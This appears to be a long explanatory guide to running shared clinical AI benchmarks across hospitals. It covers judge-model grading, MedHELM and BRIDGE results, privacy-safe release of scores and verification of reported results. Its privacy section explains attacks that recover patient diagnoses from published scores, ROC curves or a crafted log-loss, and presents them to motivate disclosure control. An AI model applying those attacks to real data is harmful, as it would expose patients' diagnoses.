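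| Agreement with clinicians | Judge models | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 notes of patient visits | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 25 answers to patients' questions | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Both sets together | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The judges came first only when the researchers combined the two sets. With so few answers, chance could explain most of these differences.

The calculation also removed any difference in how generous the raters were. Before comparing the ratings, the researchers subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided by the rater's standard deviation. If a clinician rates three answers 2, 3 and 4 and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, their agreement is perfect, even though the judge scored every answer one point higher. The 0.47 therefore measures how similarly the judges and clinicians ordered the answers, and a judge may give a 4 where a clinician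 would give a 3.

### When hospitals use different judges

How generously the judges score matters little when a hospital uses the same judges to rank several models. Bedi and colleagues tried seven combinations of three judges, and on 12 of the 13 free-text datasets every combination picked the same best and worst models.

A judge's leniency matters much more when two hospitals compare scores. Individual judges' average ratings for accuracy ranged from 3.91 to 4.36, a difference of about a tenth of the scale. The best and worst of the nine models differed by about as much at writing clinical notes. A hospital with a lenient judge could therefore report a much better score than a hospital with a strict one for equally good answers.

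The simplest solution is for every site to use the same version of the same judge, but some sites may not be able to. A judge reads the patient's note along with the answer, so it needs the same privacy protection as the model being tested. MedHELM's default judges for one of its note-writing tests are hosted models, and a hospital without access to them may get blank scores. The hospital could run a smaller judge on its own computers, but someone would first have to compare that judge's scores with clinicians' scores.

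The committee can measure how the sites' judges differ by giving them all the same synthetic cases. It might write 100 notes, each with a fixed answer for the judges to grade. Some answers would contain deliberate errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning sign. Clinicians would grade the answers once, and every site would run its judge on them before and after the benchmark, and whenever the judge changed. Because the cases are invented, the sites could send back every individual grade.

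Suppose Hospital A's judge gives the synthetic answers an average of 4.3 and Hospital B's judge gives the same answers 3.9. On their own notes, Hospital A reports 4.4 and Hospital B reports 4.2. Hospital A appears to be ahead by 0.2, but its judge scored the same synthetic answers 0.4 higher, so Hospital B may be ahead by 0.2. This correction is rough because a judge that gives higher scores on tidy synthetic notes may not do so to the same degree on real ones. It would be safer to use the synthetic cases only to decide which scores can be compared.

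The same cases can show whether a judge has changed over time. If the difference between a judge's grades for the same answer in two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, 100 answers would measure a shift in its average grade to within about 0.16 points. The committee should keep the cases confidential so that they don't end up in a judge's training data.

### What the MedHELM study found

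Bedi and colleagues tested nine models with the same prompts and published the results in January 2026. In the earlier version of the study, they describe setting the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into an answer.

| Model | Developer | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66% | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 66% | 0.77 |
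| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 63% | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 63% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 58% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 43% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 37% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Meta | 30% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 23% | 0.68 |

A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with other models that it won across the 37 benchmarks. This measure exaggerates the differences between models, because a model can win often by small margins. DeepSeek R1 won almost three times as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its average score was only 0.07 higher.

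The models scored highest at communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89) and writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85), and lowest at administrative work (0.53 to 0.63). Differences in grading may explain part of this gap. Judge models graded the note-writing tasks and gave average clarity ratings of at least 4.7 out of 5, while the administrative tasks had fixed answers.

Models' rankings on general benchmarks poorly predicted their rankings on medical ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in the 86th percentile on general benchmarks and the 44th on MedHELM.

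Developers have since released much stronger models than these nine. By 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the public leaderboard with a win rate of 0.703, followed by its o4-mini with 0.697, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question on a forecasting site. These win rates can't be compared with the study's 66%, because a win rate depends on which other models were tested. Release 4.0.0 of MedHELM covers 13 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. A hospital choosing a model now will probably learn more from the study about which tasks to test than about which model to buy.

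### From exam questions to clinical text

BRIDGE, another large benchmark, shows how much exam scores can differ from results on clinical text. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on its 87 tasks, which span nine languages and include finding drug names, predicting outcomes and assigning billing codes. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* has since published the study. Sixty-eight of the tasks use hospital notes or case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Several tasks draw on MIMIC, a well-known research archive of real hospital records, although Bedi and colleagues describe BRIDGE as not using real patient records.

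DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on a set of US licensing exam questions but only 44.2 out of 100 on the BRIDGE benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on BRIDGE without worked examples in the prompt, at 44.8, and GPT-4o matched DeepSeek-R1's 44.2. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* wrongly attributes DeepSeek-R1's 92 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.8 to a single model.

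The exam questions are multiple choice, while BRIDGE's overall score averages several metrics. The two scores are therefore not on the same scale, and the gap does not mean that the model understands only half as much in a hospital. The best scores ranged from 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another to 9.9 for matching text to standard codes, with 49.4 for finding medical terms. The study has no clinician scores on the same tasks, so it is unclear what a good human score would be.

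Some of the errors came from the prompts. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to each prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Without examples, the three best models were only 0.6 points apart, so the prompt affected the score much more than the choice among those three models. Asking models to reason step by step helped only 11 of the 95, and only slightly.

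A benchmark committee should supply the worked examples along with the prompt, because if each hospital picked its own, the scores would partly reflect how helpful those examples were. Using synthetic examples would also avoid putting one patient's note into the prompt for another.

Newer results favour models that a hospital could run itself. In April 2026, the leaderboard for *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covered 107 models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 46.7 and led the ranking of models tested without examples in the prompt. The closed models near the top dated from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking doesn't show that open models have overtaken the best closed ones.

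### Where the model runs and what it costs

Wu and colleagues left out OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because they could not access them in HIPAA-compliant systems. Hospitals face the same limit, because they can test a hosted model on their notes only if their contract with the company allows it. In the United States, this normally means a business associate agreement.

The contract should specify how long the vendor keeps prompts and answers, who can read them and whether the vendor may train on them. Many vendors store prompts for a time by default, for example to look for misuse, and turn this off only for customers who arrange it. Extra features such as web search or file storage may have different terms. The hospital should test the settings with an invented note before it sends a real one, and do the same for any hosted model that grades the answers.

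Many hospitals reach hosted models through their own secure account with a cloud company. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Stanford, which offers 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The notes leave the building but stay in an environment that the hospital controls.

A hospital can instead use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. The hospital can run it without a network connection and keep the exact version indefinitely, so it can repeat an old test years later. The main limit is hardware. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needs about 670 GB of memory even at one byte per parameter. Gemma 4 31B needs about 65 GB at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one large graphics processor but leaves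 limited room for long records.

Much smaller models run on cheaper equipment but may not be good enough. Bedi and colleagues tested three models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and none got more than about 9% of the medical calculations right. Some patients' records were also too long to fit in the memory of the researchers' local computers.

Evaluating a model on the whole MedHELM suite cost between $805 and $1,850 at May 2025 prices. These are upper estimates because they assume every answer was as long as the settings allowed. For the cheaper models, most of the money went to grading. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4o mini cost $39 to run and $766 to grade.

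When a hospital tests a model on its own notes, clinicians' time will usually cost more than the computing. Stanford pays an average of $0.16 per query in ChatEHR, its tool for asking a language model questions about a patient's record. At that price, running one model on 500 notes would cost $80. Labelling the same notes at 15 minutes each would take a doctor 125 hours.

For each fixed task, such as finding patients who may be eligible for hospice care, Stanford staff keep a set of real records with answers that clinicians have checked. They reuse these records to rerun the test whenever a vendor updates or retires the model. They also extract some of the same records again from time to time, which can reveal a fault in the data supply unrelated to the model.

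This approach works less well for ChatEHR's chat window, where clinicians can ask anything. Only 10 of the 20 most common tasks in the chat window matched a task in MedHELM, so Shah and colleagues also checked a sample of real conversations from September to December 2025. In 719 summaries of patients' records, they estimated an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. In an earlier pilot, the errors were mostly about the order of events, numbers such as lab results, who had done what, and the purpose of a patient's care.

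## Keeping patient information out of the released scores

Scores generally carry far less information than model updates, as Karargyris and colleagues point out, but even one score could carry enough to reveal a diagnosis. An accuracy with three decimal places can take 1,001 values, enough to encode the answers to almost ten yes-or-no questions, and whether a patient had sepsis is just one such question. Before releasing a score, a hospital therefore has to check what someone could learn by combining it with other scores or with what they already know.

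### Subtracting one score from another

Suppose a site reports that the sepsis model was right about 171 of 200 patients, or 85.5%. Staff then find a hospital stay they had left out by mistake, and the site reports 172 of 201, or 85.6%. Neither figure alone reveals anything about an individual, but together they show that the model was right about the added patient. Anyone who knew who that patient was and had seen the model's alert for them would then know that the patient had sepsis.

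Statisticians call this differencing. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) describes it as a risk when two statistics use the same data except for one or two extra observations.

Rounding to whole percentages hides the change here, because both scores become 86%. That could mean 171 or 172 correct answers out of 200, and 172 or 173 out of 201, so the model could have been right or wrong about the added patient. But rounding does not always hide this. If the model had been wrong, the second score would have been 171 of 201, which rounds to 85%. Adding a patient cannot reduce the number of correct answers, so a fall from 86% to 85% would prove that the model got that patient wrong. It is safer not to publish both scores.

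The same problem arises with subgroups. OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server*, a guide for researchers using a secure platform for English health records, gives an example with two tables of heart disease by age. Among people aged 21 to 30, the table for everyone lists 8 cases in 20 people, and the table for men lists 7 cases in 19. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the only woman in the group has heart disease. Publishing benchmark scores for all patients and for men likewise lets readers work out the scores for women.

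In some small groups, a score can reveal patients' diagnoses without any subtraction. If three patients in an ethnic group received alerts and the positive predictive value for that group is 100%, all three had sepsis. Leaving out the number of patients may not help, since a sensitivity of 0.857 in a group with fewer than ten sepsis cases can only be 6 out of 7.

### Exact curves and exact scores

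An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. To draw the curve, the scoring code starts with a threshold so high that nobody gets an alert, then lowers it past one patient at a time. The curve moves up a step if that patient had sepsis and right a step if not. An exact curve that goes up, up, right, up, right lists five diagnoses from highest to lowest predicted risk: sepsis, sepsis, no sepsis, sepsis, no sepsis. Anyone who can work out where a patient falls in that order can read off that patient's diagnosis.

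Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, describe an attacker who knows every record but one. The attacker tries each possible label for the missing patient and sees which one reproduces the published ROC curve. Few real attackers would know that much, but *DPAUC* (2022) cites earlier work by Matthews and Harel, who accurately reconstructed the data behind an ROC curve from the curve and a subset of the data. Matthews and Harel (2015), in *Examining statistical disclosure issues involving digital images of ROC curves*, later studied the curves as images, which is how papers usually present them. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers not to rely on a plot being too small to read, and to provide the underlying counts for checking.

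A single score can reveal even more if the attacker chooses the model's predictions. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that one exact log-loss score can reveal every label in a test set of any size. The attack uses prime numbers as odds. Suppose the attacker's model gives three patients odds of sepsis of 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. From the log loss, the attacker can calculate the product of the odds for the patients who had sepsis. If the product is 10, the first and third patients had sepsis, because only 2 × 5 gives 10. The paper also cites an attack that recovers all the labels from repeated AUROC scores, using at most two scores per patient.

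The owner would still have to identify the patients, and a score limited to three decimal places is too short to hold a long list of labels. The committee should also limit how often an owner can submit a changed model to be tested on the same patients.

### Files that come with the scores

A more ordinary danger is that someone uploads the wrong file. MedHELM is built on HELM, general testing software that saves much more than scores. The table combines file descriptions from HELM's *Tutorial* with file sizes from its public results folder for one model's summaries of call-centre conversations.

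| File | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| scenario_state.json | Every request to the model and every response | 6.0 MB |
| per_instance_stats.json | Scores for each case | 1.4 MB |
| display_requests.json and display_predictions.json | Prompts and answers for the web page | 1.3 MB |
| instances.json | The test cases | 0.8 MB |
| stats.json | Scores over all cases | 0.02 MB |

If a hospital ran its own notes through MedHELM and uploaded the whole output folder, it would release the notes too. A benchmark committee needs only the scores file, which makes up about 0.2% of the folder. Staff should copy the approved scores into a new file and upload only that.

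Other files need the same care. In the example in CRFM's guide, judge models must explain every grade, and an explanation can quote the patient's note. An error log may contain the record that caused a crash. Scores for individual cases can identify patients even without names, for instance if the rows are in order of admission. Staff who want to illustrate a typical mistake in a report should use an invented patient.

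### Disclosure control, step by step

Disclosure control starts before the first run, when the committee lists the permitted outputs. Anything not on the list stays in the hospital. For the sepsis and note-reading tasks, the list might look like this.

| Output | Can it leave the hospital? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, sensitivity and similar scores for all patients | Yes, rounded |
| AUROC | Yes, to two decimal places |
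| ROC curve | Only as rounded results at a few fixed thresholds |
| Calibration | Only as averages over at least 10 patients with similar predicted risks |
| Subgroup scores | Only if every count behind them is at least 10 |
| Prompts, answers, judges' explanations and scores for each case | No |
| Error logs | No, but staff can describe the error in their own words |

The next step is to apply a minimum cell size to every count behind a score, as well as to the total. If a subgroup has 10 sepsis patients and the model flagged 6 of them, the site should withhold the sensitivity, because the counts behind it are 6 and 4.

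According to Ritchie's guide, three is the only minimum cell size with a clear statistical justification. If a cell contains two patients, either can subtract their own data and learn about the other. Most organisations choose five or ten to leave a margin and make differencing harder. Ritchie (2022) traces the use of ten to the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. Tests there on random data suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very quickly once the minimum exceeds five or six. The analysis has since been lost, so ten is a cautious convention.

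Organisations also differ on whether to release counts of zero. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the rules of a British research database, blocks every count below 10, including zero. OpenSAFELY generally allows zeros but warns that some can reveal information about patients. In the sepsis benchmark, zero false alarms would mean that every patient with an alert had sepsis, so the site should withhold that result.

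After removing the small counts, the site rounds the rest. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* recommends hiding counts of 7 or fewer and rounding the others to the nearest 5. The platform used to hide only counts up to 5, so a published 5 meant the true count was 6 or 7. Now the smallest published count above zero is 10, and the true count could be anything from 8 to 12.

The site should calculate its percentages from the rounded counts, since exact percentages could reveal the exact counts. In the subtraction example, 171 of 200 and 172 of 201 would both become 170 of 200, or 85%. This would hide the added patient whether or not the model was right about them. But every fixed rounding rule has boundaries, and a rise from 172 to 173 correct answers would still change the published count from 170 to 175. Rounding also distorts results more at small sites. OpenSAFELY has found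 that it makes little difference to most results from its very large population, but at a site with 40 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 32 out of 40 would fall from 80% to 75%.

The site then looks for hidden counts that someone could recover by subtraction. Suppose it reports 330 sepsis patients in total, with 180, 96 and 48 in three ethnic groups, and hides a fourth group of 6. Anyone can subtract the three groups from the total and get 6, so the site has to hide a second group, merge the two smallest groups or leave out the total. Duke's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements* extends this rule across different tables, figures and manuscripts. The person checking the scores therefore needs a record of what the hospital has already published about the same patients.

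Fixed release dates prevent most subtraction of one release from another. A site could publish once a year and include only patients admitted since the last release, so that no patient appears in two releases. If staff later found one missing stay, they would keep the correction inside the hospital. HBS (2026), which gives researchers access to Northern Ireland's health data, similarly tells them not to resubmit cleared results or add to a cleared file. Reporting scores before and after correcting a single label also reveals something about the patient whose label changed, so a site should publish both sets only if it corrected at least ten labels.

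The last step is human review. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* requires two trained checkers to assess every release independently. In the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), about 55% of 75 review requests took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30. The wait for clearance can be longer than the check itself, since HBS allows up to 20 working days to clear most final results.

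Ritchie advises checkers to start by assuming that nobody can be identified, then look for a specific and plausible chain of events that would prove this wrong. Nobody can show that identification is impossible, so a checker who demanded proof would never release anything. The guide also assumes that researchers are not trying to smuggle data out. This assumption is less safe in a benchmark, where an outside company wrote the model, so the checker should reject any file that departs from the fixed format. Passing this review does not by itself show that a table meets the legal standard for de-identified data.

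### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets several hospitals publish a total without showing their individual figures to anyone. In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, Xu and Cormode (2025) explain that each participant masks its figure with random numbers that cancel out when the coordinator adds the masked figures together.

Suppose the model was right about 171 patients at Hospital A, 240 at B and 95 at C. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B choose 5,210, A and C choose 830, and B and C choose 2,940.

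| Hospital | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 171 | + 5,210 + 830 | 6,211 |
| B | 240 | − 5,210 + 2,940 | −2,030 |
| C | 95 | − 830 − 2,940 | −3,675 |
| Total | 506 | 0 | 506 |

The committee learns that the total is 506, but not how many correct answers came from each hospital. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that nobody can learn anything about a hospital's count from its masked count alone. They can also still produce a total if a few hospitals drop out.

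Secure aggregation doesn't protect the total. If Hospital C adds one patient and the total rises to 507, the subtraction attack still works. Hospitals A and B could also share their counts and subtract them from 506 to find C's. And because the committee can't see individual hospitals' scores, it can't compare hospitals or notice that one of them read lactate in the wrong units. This makes secure aggregation more useful for small subgroups than for a benchmark's main scores.

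### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one patient from a published result, whatever else they know. The hospital adds random noise to the result before releasing it. Formally, a method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient and for every possible result s,

Pr[M(D) = s] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = s]

Here e is about 2.718, and the hospital chooses epsilon (ε). A smaller epsilon gives more privacy and requires more noise. At an epsilon of 1, changing one patient can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely. If an attacker knows how the model did on 199 of 200 patients and thinks it equally likely to have been right or wrong about the last one, then after seeing the noisy accuracy, the attacker can be at most 73% sure whether the model was right about that patient.

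The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. Its scale is the most that one patient can change the result, divided by epsilon. In the version that Stoddard and colleagues call bounded, the two datasets have the same number of patients and differ in only one of them. Replacing one patient out of 200 changes the number of correct answers by at most one, and the accuracy by at most 1/200. At an epsilon of 1, the scale is therefore 0.005 with 200 patients and 0.05 with 20.

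The noise is within three times its scale about 95% of the time. The table compares this range with the ordinary chance error for a model that is correct for 85% of patients.

| Patients | Scale of the noise | 95% range of the noise | 95% range of chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | ±0.15 points | ±1.6 points |
| 200 | 0.005 | ±1.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 20 | 0.05 | ±15 points | ±16 points |

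Testing on a tenth as many patients makes the noise ten times larger but chance error only about three times larger. The noise barely matters with 200 patients, where it widens the overall range from ±4.9 points to about ±5.1, but with 20 patients it widens the range from ±16 points to about ±21.

Privacy loss also adds up across results about the same patients. Two such results, each at an epsilon of 1, have a combined epsilon of 2, while losses for separate groups of patients do not add up. This is a serious problem for a benchmark that tests many models on the same patients. If a site with 200 patients tested 41 models, the number in the brain-tumour competition, and split a total epsilon of 1 equally, the noise for each model would have a scale of 0.205, which would make most of the scores useless. Tighter methods of calculating the total loss help, but a committee would probably still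 have to test fewer models or accept a larger epsilon.

ROC curves have a similar problem because they combine results at many thresholds. With the simplest method in Stoddard and colleagues' paper, a curve with 100 thresholds needs noise with a scale of 201 patients in every count, which would obscure the real counts at a site with 50 sepsis cases. Their own method chooses fewer thresholds and adds noise more efficiently, and it can distinguish between models that differ substantially. In Xu and Cormode's method, each site counts patients within ranges of predicted risk and adds a share of the noise, so that the combined counts have just enough for privacy. The area between their curves and the true ones was often about 0.001 or less, and the error stayed low at an epsilon of 1 or less. But the possible error grows as the number of patients with the condition falls. *Differentially Private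 Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2025) also found that noise matters less in larger datasets.

A hospital should also check the settings behind any claim of differential privacy. Schalk, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, estimated the AUROC across sites with an error below 0.01 in most of their simulations. They used a weaker form of differential privacy with a second setting, delta, which they describe as the probability that the privacy guarantee fails. They used delta values from 0.1 to 0.5, although delta is normally far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. Their method also sends a noisy predicted risk for every patient, which a benchmark that releases only scores would not allow.

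### When privacy hides unfairness

All of these protections affect small groups most, and those groups are often the ones that most need a fairness check. Suppose a model is right about 85% of patients overall but only 70% of the 20 patients at the site who belong to a minority group. Noise of up to 15 points could hide the whole difference or double it. A minimum cell size would probably remove the result, because the model was wrong about only 6 of those patients. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, guidance for UK government statisticians, warns that there is little point in collecting data if protection makes the results useless.

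The hospital can still examine the exact results internally. Its AI oversight group can see that the model was wrong about 6 of the 20 patients, have a doctor read those 6 patients' charts, and decide whether to keep using the model. This review doesn't require adding noise to the results or releasing them, so a hospital should do it whatever it publishes.

For the public result, hospitals can pool their patients. If ten hospitals each have 20 patients in the group, secure aggregation can produce a single score for all 200, which reduces the scale of the noise from 0.05 to 0.005. But a pooled score can hide one hospital where the model fails badly. A hospital could instead combine several years of its own patients, but the result would come late and the model might have changed by then.

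The committee can also publish fewer breakdowns. If it splits an epsilon of 1 equally among age, sex and ethnicity, the noise for the group of 20 has a scale of 0.15. Publishing only the ethnicity breakdown reduces it to 0.05. Merging small groups also reduces the noise, but a category such as "other" can combine a group on which the model performs well with one on which it performs badly. Sites should mark withheld results clearly so that readers do not mistake a gap for a good result.

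## Reporting a score that outsiders can check

A table of scores that has passed disclosure control is safe to publish, but readers can't interpret it unless they know what the hospital tested and how. The table below is a complete report on the sepsis benchmark from a fictional site, Hartwell Hospital. The hospital rounded its counts to the nearest 5 and calculated the percentages from the rounded counts. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

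| Item | Hartwell's report |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Sepsis benchmark 2.1, scoring code 2.1.3 |
| Model | SepsisRisk 3.4, with the container's full hash; alert at a predicted risk of 8% |
| Registration | December 2024, before the first admission |
| Dates of records | 1 January to 31 December 2025, except 1 to 14 March |
| Exclusions | Of 9,200 stays: 600 with sepsis before the four-hour mark, 450 that ended before it, 150 with no arrival time |
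| Patients and events | 8,000 stays by 6,900 patients; sepsis within 24 hours in 240 stays (3%) |
| Label source | Committee's Sepsis-3 code. Doctors confirmed 85 of 100 "sepsis" labels and overturned fewer than 10 of 300 "no sepsis" labels |
| AUROC | 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84); reference model 0.74 (0.70 to 0.78) |
| Calibration | 300 cases predicted, 240 observed; ratio 0.80 (0.71 to 0.91) |
| Sensitivity | 150 of 240, 63% (56% to 68%) |
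| Positive predictive value | 150 of 950 alerts, 16% (14% to 18%) |
| Sensitivity by age | Under 65: 45 of 80, 56% (45% to 67%). 65 and over: 105 of 160, 66% (58% to 73%) |
| Sensitivity by sex | Women: 70 of 110, 64% (54% to 72%). Men: 80 of 130, 62% (53% to 69%) |
| Sensitivity by ethnicity | White: 95 of 145, 66% (57% to 73%). Black: 25 of 40, 63% (47% to 76%). Asian: 15 of 30, 50% (33% to 67%). Two groups withheld |
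| Failed runs | One run ran out of memory and gave no scores. The next finished but gave no prediction for 35 stays, which count as zero risk |
| Departures from protocol | Two weeks left out because the laboratory system was down; decided before scoring |
| Funding and ties | The hospital paid for the test and is a customer of the model owner. One doctor who checked labels advised the owner until 2024 |

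The version numbers matter because a new version can perform very differently, as Epic's sepsis model did. The benchmark changes too. MedHELM's leaderboard has numbered releases, and CRFM's guide explains how to reopen an old one, so if a report gives the release number, readers can still interpret its score after the leaderboard is updated.

The exclusions show that 600 of Hartwell's sepsis cases began before the four-hour mark and 240 in the following day, so the model's sensitivity of 63% does not cover most of the patients with sepsis. The report counts patients as well as stays because the hospital learns less from several stays by one person than from the same number of stays by different people.

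A low error rate in the label checks can still mean many missed cases across the whole dataset. If the doctors overturned 3 of the 300 "no sepsis" labels they checked, the error rate would be 1%. Across all 7,760 stays with that label, this would mean about 78 missed cases, a third as many as the hospital counted.

Hartwell has to report every metric in the protocol because each one alone could give a different impression. The AUROC looks respectable, but the model predicted a quarter more cases than occurred, and five in six alerts were false. The subgroup results show a gap for Asian patients, but the interval is so wide that chance could explain it. Without the interval, a reader might take the 50% figure as a firm finding.

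The report should also list runs that could not be completed. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) describes early work on MedHELM in which researchers completed 170 of 186 planned runs. They could not run the two smallest models on eight private datasets because of limits in their secure computing environment. Some models also scored poorly because they refused to answer medical questions or ignored the required format. A hospital should report refusals and format errors separately from wrong answers, since a better prompt might fix them.

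Ties to a model's owner are a reason to check a score more closely, though they don't make it wrong. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* disclosed that several of its authors worked for Microsoft, three had done work for OpenAI and one advised Google. All three companies had models in the study. The paper said the outside work was unrelated to the study.

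### What reporting guidelines add

Most of Hartwell's lines correspond to items in TRIPOD+AI. The original 2015 TRIPOD checklist had 22 items, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, and was written because studies left out facts that other researchers needed to retest a model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the checklist for machine learning. It now has 27 items, including ones on fairness, funding, conflicts of interest, registration, and access to data and code.

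TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends the guideline to language models. A report on a note-reading task would therefore add the exact prompt, the settings, the judge models and the number of times the hospital ran each case. The number of runs matters because a language model can give different answers to the same input, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains.

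Researchers often leave these details out. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* covered 23 studies and found that many did not say how they prompted the model and few shared their code. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, none of the eight studies gave its prompts in full, and three gave no information about them.

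A shared benchmark makes good reporting easier because the committee can describe the prompt, label rules and metrics once for every site. Each site then describes only its own data and anything it did differently. It can also attach a completed checklist that shows where each item appears; *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes one.

### Checking a test that nobody outside can rerun

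Readers can check some of Hartwell's arithmetic. The exclusions and the included stays add up to 9,200, and sensitivity and positive predictive value both use the same 150 correct alerts. But a hospital that invented its data could also make the numbers add up. Scientists would usually check the result by having someone else repeat the analysis, but no outsider can get the records. Even for MedHELM, outsiders can at most rerun the public and gated benchmarks and see whether the models rank in a similar order.

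Several partial checks exist, and they catch different problems.

Before the run, the hospital registers it by filing a dated public statement of the model version, the period, the threshold and the metrics. This shows that it didn't change them after seeing the scores, unless it ran the test in secret before registering. Hartwell ruled this out by registering before the first patient in the test period arrived. Because it also filed the model's hash, readers know that the model could not have trained on these patients' stays.

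A digital signature shows that the scoring code came from the committee and hasn't been altered. Attestation, the hardware proof used in confidential computing, shows that the scores came from running that code on a dataset with a particular hash. It can't show that the dataset describes real patients or that its labels are right, so an attested score can still be wrong.

The committee can find faulty data by comparing a reference model's scores across all sites. MedPerf already runs such a model at every site as a compatibility test. If it scores between 0.70 and 0.78 at most sites and 0.55 at one, that site may have read lactate in the wrong units. The site may instead have unusually difficult cases, so a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of an error. The reference model will miss a fault in any measurement it doesn't use.

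The committee sends each site a set of invented hospital stays with known answers, including awkward cases such as a blood result that arrives a minute after the four-hour mark. The site must reproduce the expected labels and scores exactly. This tests the software but not the real records. The test covers more if staff enter the invented patients in a practice copy of the hospital's record system, because the cases then also pass through the local translation of codes and units.

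An outside auditor who signs the necessary privacy agreements can read charts at the hospital, relabel them and watch the code run. If 5% of labels were wrong, a random sample of 60 charts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. At 15 minutes a chart, reviewing them would take 15 hours. The auditor should sample "sepsis" and "no sepsis" stays separately, because 60 charts drawn from all of Hartwell's stays would include only about two sepsis cases. Such an audit is the strongest check on the labels, provided that neither the hospital nor the model owner chooses the auditor.

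A second team in the hospital can rebuild the test set from the written rules without seeing the first team's code. Suppose the first team finds 240 stays, the second finds 225, and 215 appear on both lists. The teams then examine the 35 stays that appear on only one list, each of which may come from a coding mistake or an ambiguous rule. Both teams would miss a flaw in the records they share, and both work for the hospital.

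Registration, the reference model and synthetic cases cost little once the committee has set them up, so every site should use them. Audits cost more, so the committee could audit four of the 32 sites each year, chosen at random. Every hospital would then have a one in eight chance of a visit and a reason to keep its records of the test in order.

### Certified and contributed results

The overview diagram in the MedHELM study labels results as either "certified" or "contributed". The labels suggest that the MedHELM team stands behind certified results, which would include its own runs of submitted models on its private data. Contributed results would come from outside groups, such as a hospital that ran MedHELM on its own notes and sent in the scores.

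UII-AI's *MedVidBench Leaderboard*, for models that interpret medical videos, makes a similar distinction between scored and verified results. Anyone can run a model on their own machine and upload its predictions, which the organisers' server scores against hidden answers. A model can appear on the official leaderboard only if its owner gives the organisers access to it so that they can verify the results.

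On MedVidBench, the organisers hold the correct answers and need to verify that the named model made the predictions. On a hospital benchmark, by contrast, the committee can inspect the model, but only the hospital can see the labels. Certifying a hospital's result would therefore require an audit of the labels as well as proof that the right model ran.

Even then, readers of a "certified" score would be relying only on the certifier's word. Stanford supplies many of MedHELM's private records and also runs the models on them, so its results are independent of most model owners but not of the data holder. It would help if a leaderboard stated who ran each model, who made the labels and who checked them.

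### Picking the winner inflates its score

An honest, carefully checked score can still be too high if a hospital reports the best of many. Suppose the hospital tests 20 models on 200 patients. Every model has a true accuracy of 0.80, and the models make their errors independently. The observed scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or 0.028. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, which gives 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.028, or about 0.85.

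A single model would have about a 4% chance of scoring at least 0.85. With 20 models, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 60%. If the hospital bought the highest-scoring model and tested it on new patients, it should expect a score of 0.80. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult patients, so their scores usually differ less than in this example.

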